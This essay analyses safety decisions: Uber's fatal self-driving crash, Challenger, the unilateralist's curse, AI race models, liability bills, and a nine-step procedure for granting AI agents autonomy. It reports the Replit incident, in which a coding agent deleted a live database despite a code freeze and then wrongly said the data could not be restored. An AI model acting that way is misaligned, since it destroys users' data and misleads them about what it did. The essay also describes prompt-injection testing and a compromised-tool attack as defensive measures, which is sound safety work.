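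The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movement. It was not able to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. The car hit her at 39 mph.

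The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

| Uber's choice | Reason | Added risk | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold off emergency braking for one second, then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash | To avoid violent reactions to false alarms | The car neither stopped in time nor slowed enough to soften the impact | Removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact |
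| Switch off Volvo's built-in emergency braking | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | The car lost an independent backup | Changed the radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on |
| Use one operator instead of two | To run more test cars, after a tablet made it easier to log events | Nobody else watched the road or the operator | Restored the second operator |
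| Rarely review video of the operators | None given | Phone use could go unnoticed | Installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor |

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Uber also had warnings from its occasional video checks, which had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. It had no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management.

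Uber gained more test cars and fewer false alarms from these choices. Herzberg was killed, and the operator lost her job. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023). The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, but the company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program (Fortune, 2019).

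The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's drug impairment and her decision to cross outside a crosswalk. One death cannot prove that Uber's choices carried more risk than they were worth. But the precautions were evidently feasible, since Uber made the repairs within nine months and reported no increase in false alarms without the braking delay, at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

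Regulation did not solve this problem either. Arizona required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that state bodies had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

### How approvals drift

Uber used two people per car until late 2017. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". The operator had completed the same route 73 times, but by the rule of three, 73 trips without harm would rule out only failure rates above about 4% per trip. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which is much better evidence, but some of those trips may have had two people in the car.

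The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a sealed joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they analyzed the damage and concluded that enough margin remained, and the next shuttle returned safely. They came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning, a change Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

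Vaughan's most important finding was that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, so disciplining rule-breakers would not have prevented the Challenger launch. The night before, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching in the cold, but they could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without a disaster ruled out only failure rates above about 12%.

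Small increases in risk add up if each approval uses the last one as its reference point. A manager who accepts 20% more risk at each of ten reviews ends up accepting about six times the original amount, without approving a large increase at any one review.

An independent approver can stop this by comparing each proposal with the original limit. That person should not gain from going ahead or have past approvals to defend. After the crash, Uber moved its safety and training teams into a department separate from development and testing, and let any employee ask for a halt. Independence helps less if the approver sees only the project's own analysis. NASA reviewed its launches at several levels, and the reassuring account of the seals passed through them.

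Relaxing a limit is not always drift. For example, when Perseverance's planners weakened the check on wheel slip, they based the weaker check on a physical limit, not only on the absence of accidents.

### When any one of several can go ahead

When several organizations can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgment, the action happens too often, even if all the organizations care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

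In their model, each assessor's estimate is the action's true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, an assessor wrongly approves when the error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that five independent assessors all refuse is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one approves about 58% of the time. The most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, much as in the optimizer's curse.

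| Rule for five assessors | Chance of taking a bad action (value −1) | Chance of missing a good one (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 3% |
| All must approve | 0.01% | 58% |

The last row shows the danger of requiring more and more signatures. A majority vote does well on both counts, but the assessors must know of one another and agree to be bound by the result. Without a vote, each assessor can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one example, where the true values vary as much as the errors, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two assessors and 1 for four.

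*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw affecting all decision-makers, because those who take it into account can adjust. The 58% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading test, the chance falls toward 16%.

Critics also doubt that unilateral action has done net harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. Cases like Ellsberg's seem a good reason to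 protect whistleblowers, but a weak one for letting one company take an irreversible risk on everyone's behalf.

### A race between developers

Competition gives organizations another reason to cut precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

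A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by 1/µ per unit. Each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster likelier in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s × e / µ = 1/n, so

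s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

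More teams, more enmity between them and more knowledge of capabilities all make disaster more likely in this race. Each team already suffers fully from any disaster it causes, so making developers bear their own losses would not end the race.

The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything, that giving up safety always makes a team faster, and that all teams feel the same enmity. Readers commenting on *AI arms race* objected that an AI must be safe in some respects to be useful at all, and that the model has no regulator. Real developers also release many AI systems, so a developer whose system causes an accident may lose customers for later ones. These objections weaken the conclusion more for faults that customers notice than for rare catastrophes. The Pentagon's January memo called military AI a race, which is the kind of thinking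 the model describes.

### If a rival would release it anyway

A developer in a race can argue that its release adds little risk because a rival will soon release something similar. This can be true, but then the release also adds little benefit, because the rival's model would supply most of it.

Suppose a model would bring users $20 million in benefits and cause $30 million in harm each month. A rival will release an equivalent model in six months regardless, and a second such model adds nothing to either total. Releasing now therefore causes a net loss of $60 million. The rival's release limits that loss to six months but does not turn it into a gain. The developer's revenue may continue long after the rival arrives, which helps explain why the argument that a rival will release anyway appeals to developers.

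The argument is stronger if the developer's model is safer than the rival's and draws users away from it. That could reduce accidents, but it would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

The forecast that a rival will release may also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would each wait if the other did. If each expects the other to release, both will release and both forecasts will come true. A company that uses this argument should therefore have evidence of its rival's plans and ask whether its own delay would change them.

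### Liability bills and joint slowdowns

Congress is considering ways to change these incentives. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would raise the developer's share of the loss in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. It may do less when criminals misuse a model, since they intend the harm.

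The developer's assets also limit what it can pay in damages, and a catastrophe could cost far more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favors strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, so the developer would pay up to a cap even if it had been careful. A cap makes the risk easier to insure but gives the developer less reason to prevent losses above it.

Developers could instead agree to slow down together, an approach like the one Armstrong and colleagues suggest for escaping a dangerous race. Antitrust law makes this difficult because competitors that agree to delay a product also limit what customers can buy. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive,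 Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from one that protects profits. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results and warnings, but it might not protect an agreement to hold back products. A government limit that binds every developer would not require such an agreement. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

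## A procedure for granting autonomy to AI agents

Most organizations that use AI agents did not build the underlying model and have little influence over the company that did. They still choose what their agents may do, and governments, companies and researchers have published frameworks for making that choice. These frameworks give good advice on limiting risk but little help in finding out whether the autonomy is worth having.

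### Five frameworks

At the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. The agent's capability determines the highest autonomy level it can be given. Reviewers start at that level and lower it until the risk is acceptable. At A1, a person calls the agent for one small task at a time. At A2, the agent may only advise. It may act under supervision at A3, pursue a goal without approval of each step at A4, and run whole operations under preset policies at A5. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system.

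IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, advises companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A companion report included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) matches ten hazards of agents with ten principles, such as giving an agent the least access it needs. Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a risk score for agents in banks.

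| Framework | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Is benefit measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A capability level and a risk questionnaire | Technical, legal and risk staff | A permission level, or a redesign | No |
| IMDA | Factors that affect the impact and likelihood of failure | Leaders set the permitted uses | A judgment on whether the residual risk is tolerable | Companies should weigh it, but get no method |
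| Casper and Mindermann | Ten hazards | Developers, deployers and cloud platforms each have duties | A list of practices, with no verdict | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility | Designers or operators choose which actions need approval | Low-risk tasks only, with autonomy added in phases | No |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Ratings for impact and autonomy, and points for tools | The business owner rates impact and the chief risk officer countersigns | One of three tiers, which sets the amount of testing | No |

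ExxonMobil has applied its framework to at least two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is capable enough for A4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Both decisions look sensible, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how much time either system saves or how much more it would save with one more level of permission. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the caution was worth the time savings given up.

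IMDA comes closest to considering benefit, because it tells companies to weigh risk against it. However, it lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is, with no equivalent list for benefits. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in license fees for the system the agent replaced, but that figure does not subtract the cost of building or running the agent.

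Dayos classifies access requests as fully reversible. It can revoke access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but it can't undo what that person read in the meantime.

The cybersecurity agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritize reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature. They also suggest considering whether to eliminate a low-value process altogether, which a team eager to use an agent could easily overlook. The restriction seems to be a starting point, because in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI for cybersecurity, beginning with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy.

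### What a score does with ratings

Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate an agent's risk as

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T,

where I is impact from 1 to 10, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is points for tools, up to 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds half a point, while one that makes irreversible changes adds five. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

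Suppose an agent that pays invoices has three read-only tools and one payment tool, so T is 6.5. People review only the exceptions, so A is 4. The business owner rates the impact, and two reasonable people could easily differ by one point. A rating of 5 gives a score of 14.6 and puts the agent in the lowest tier, which requires at least 50 sample runs. At 6, the score is 17.0 and the agent moves to the middle tier, where the minimum is 200.

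The ratings are also ordinal, so an 8 is worse than a 7 by an unknown amount. Multiplying them treats them as measured quantities. Narayanan and Nagaraj test their method on 17 simulated agents. One, which monitors trading limits, has an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 4, and scores 20.0. Another, which calculates the bank's exposure to its trading partners, has an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3, and scores 18.2. If each step on the impact scale meant ten times the loss, the second agent could do ten times as much damage as the first and still rank lower.

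Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools alone cannot lift an agent out of the lowest tier, but tools can still determine which of the two higher tiers an agent falls into. A simulated agent that reports on the bank's capital gets 24 points from impact and autonomy, and reaches the top tier at 29 only because of its tools. With 2.5 fewer tool points, the equivalent of one tool that makes reversible changes, it would score 28 and drop to the middle tier.

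The most worrying result is that an agent is always in the lowest tier if a person must approve every action, because A is then 1 and the score cannot exceed 14. A bank could therefore give an agent that executes trades only the lightest tests because someone approves each trade, even if that person never reads the requests.

A bank with hundreds of agents still needs a way to choose which to examine first. The score seems adequate for that, but the bank should not use it to decide what an agent may do.

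### Nine steps

The frameworks cover limits, stages and reviews well. GAO's old rules for sampling invoices supply most of what they lack, including a baseline, a test of the savings and an error threshold set in advance. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. Name the baseline, including the checking that people actually do and any simpler alternative.
2. Estimate the benefit, then measure it against a comparison group.
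3. List the actions that nobody can reverse.
4. Set operating limits that the agent cannot change or ignore.
5. Choose the acceptance rule before seeing any results.
6. Name the acceptance authority, and someone independent who can object.
7. Stage the authorization, and state what evidence each stage requires.
8. Fix in advance the results that will withdraw permission.
9. Return to supervised operation after every model change until the new version passes.

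### The database that Replit's agent deleted

An incident in July 2025 shows why the third and fourth steps matter. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, which he recovered by rolling the database back.

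Lemkin had given the agent an instruction, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. If he or Replit had listed irreversible actions first, deleting live data would have been near the top. The fourth step would then have prevented the loss, because an agent without write access to the live database cannot delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to prompts that tell an agent what not to do.

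The later steps would have helped less. A stopping condition takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and a long run of successful tasks would have been weak evidence about whether the agent would run a rare, destructive command.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives 100,000 supplier invoices a year. The baseline for judging an agent is the current process, in which clerks review each invoice at a cost of $4, including delay, and catch 60% of the errors. The company should also find out what ordinary software could do. If fixed rules could safely pay 40,000 of the invoices, the company should count only the agent's benefit on the other 60,000.

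The agent needs to make bank transfers, which the company may not be able to recover. It does not need to delete records, email suppliers or change their bank details, so the company does not give it tools for those tasks. The agent may pay only established suppliers, into accounts that a person has confirmed, up to a set limit per invoice and $200,000 a day in total. The daily limit caps the damage if the same fault affects many invoices.

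The payment system enforces these limits, so the agent's reasoning cannot override them. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose agent runs its payroll. Each month the human resources director authorizes the agent to use specific records and transfer up to a set amount. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

The cybersecurity agencies illustrate the danger of looser limits with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because the approvals came from a trusted agent.

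The company lets the agent act alone only if the 95% upper bound on its error rate is below half the break-even rate. Halving the break-even rate leaves room for mistakes in the other estimates. The company also assumes that every uncaught error costs as much as the largest permitted invoice.

At first, the agent only records its answers while clerks decide every payment, and auditors check those answers at $10 each. If auditors find 90% of errors, the rule of three gives the number of invoices they must check without finding an error for each stage. The savings in the table assume that the agent errs once in 5,000 invoices, but the company does not know the actual error rate beforehand.

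| Invoices the agent may pay alone | Number a year | Accepted error rate | Clean invoices needed first | Time to collect them | Audit cost | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | 60,000 | 0.67% | 500 | 2 working days | $5,000 | $236,000 |
| $500 to $2,500 | 25,000 | 0.13% | 2,500 | 5 weeks | $25,000 | $92,500 |
| $2,500 to $10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 10,000 | 1 year | $100,000 | $28,000 |

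Clerks continue to review the 5,000 invoices above $10,000. Two days would supply enough invoices for the first test, but the company should spread it over a month because month-end bills may differ from the rest.

An agent this good would pass the first test about 91% of the time, the second about 64%, and the third only about 17%. The third test also costs more than three years of the savings that passing it could bring. The company should therefore leave invoices above $2,500 with its clerks, even though this agent is good enough to pay them.

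Error rates do not cover fraud, so the company also pays testers to hide instructions in invoices. If any tester gets the agent to approve a payment it should have refused, the company delays the launch.

The chief financial officer signs the risk acceptance for each stage. The head of internal audit, whose budget does not benefit from the savings, checks the evidence and can take an objection to the board. IMDA advises people not to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a supervisor who may approve payments of up to $1,000 could not authorize the second stage.

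Once the first stage begins, the company measures the benefit by randomly assigning half the eligible invoices to continued review and comparing the full cost of the two groups, including the time clerks spend on exceptions and suppliers' complaints. If dropping review saves $2.50 an invoice instead of $4, the break-even rate falls in proportion, so the second stage needs 4,000 clean invoices instead of 2,500.

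### Withdrawing permission

Each quarter, auditors check a random 200 of the smallest invoices that the agent paid alone and a random 1,000 of those between $500 and $2,500. If they find two or more errors in either sample, the agent loses permission to pay invoices of that size alone. If the agent's error rate rose to the break-even rate, this rule would have about a 69% chance of stopping it each quarter. If the error rate were one in 5,000, the rule would wrongly stop the agent in less than 2% of quarters.

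A single payment to an unconfirmed account or above the ceiling should stop all payments immediately, whatever the error rate, because it means that a control outside the agent has failed. The accounts supervisor can suspend the agent at once, but only the chief financial officer can restart it.

A new model version also returns the agent to supervised operation. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as the vendor changes the model, until the agent passes validation again. IMDA suggests that model updates may need a full governance review, while small prompt changes get a lighter one.

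Retesting after a model change can determine whether autonomy is profitable. The second stage earns $52,500 a year after subtracting $40,000 for routine audits. Repeating the full test would cost $25,000 and forfeit five weeks of savings, so two model changes a year would turn the gain into a loss. A cheaper test reruns the 2,500 invoices whose correct answers the auditors already know, then adds 500 new ones. It costs about $7,000, including a week of lost savings, so the company could run it every quarter and still gain about $25,000 a year. The 500 new invoices alone would rule out only error rates above 0.67%, so the cheaper test depends on the stored invoices still resembling current ones.

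A change in the agent's surroundings can matter as much as a new model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that one organization governs from agents that deal with those of other organizations. If suppliers start using their own agents to dispute late payments, the company no longer controls every agent involved and its tests no longer represent the work, so it would need to decide again whether to grant autonomy.

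### Objections

Critics can object that the procedure is slow. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. IMDA reported in mid-2026 that the second phase, which extends the agents to other agencies, was only beginning. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would have roughly quadrupled in that time. An organization that moves this carefully may restrict an agent based on evidence about a much weaker one.

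But GovTech's developers could use the agents throughout, and the agency used the time to build central logging and test its safeguards. It also learned that constant approval requests were wearing people out, and let agents run some commands freely inside an isolated environment. The case does not show whether the delay prevented enough harm to be worthwhile.

In the invoice example, waiting a month for the first stage costs the company about $20,000 in savings. If the agent's error rate were actually 3%, a company that started without a test would lose about $25,000 a month until someone noticed. The wait is therefore worthwhile if the company seriously doubts the agent, but less so if it already has good evidence from the same kind of work. Low-risk uses can go through a shorter process. At the drug company MSD, for example, only agents with more autonomy need a full impact assessment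 or an architecture review.

Another objection is that scores look more exact than they are. This is true of the bank score, and also of the invoice figures, because the 60% catch rate and the $4 review cost are estimates. It helps to check which errors would change the decision. Even if clerks caught every mistake, the break-even rate for invoices of up to $2,500 would be 0.16%, still above the accepted 0.13%. The decision is more sensitive to the cost of review. If dropping review saved less than $2 an invoice, the accepted rate could be too high, so the company should focus on measuring that cost.

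Approval can also become a formality. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, but planting errors tests reviewers more directly. The company could slip 20 wrong invoices a month into the clerks' remaining work and investigate if the clerks catch seven or fewer. Clerks who catch 60% of errors would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months, and clerks whose catch rate had fallen to 30% would trigger one in about 77%.

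The senior people who accept the risk are harder to test. In both of ExxonMobil's published cases, the reviewers approved one level of autonomy below what the system was capable of, which suggests that they do use their power to restrict. But two cases that the company chose to publish are weak evidence, and outright refusal is rare under its procedure because reviewers can nearly always approve a lower level. An organization can at least record how often its acceptance authority refuses or reduces a request. If that never happens over many requests, the board should pick a few approvals and ask the person who signed them to explain the evidence.
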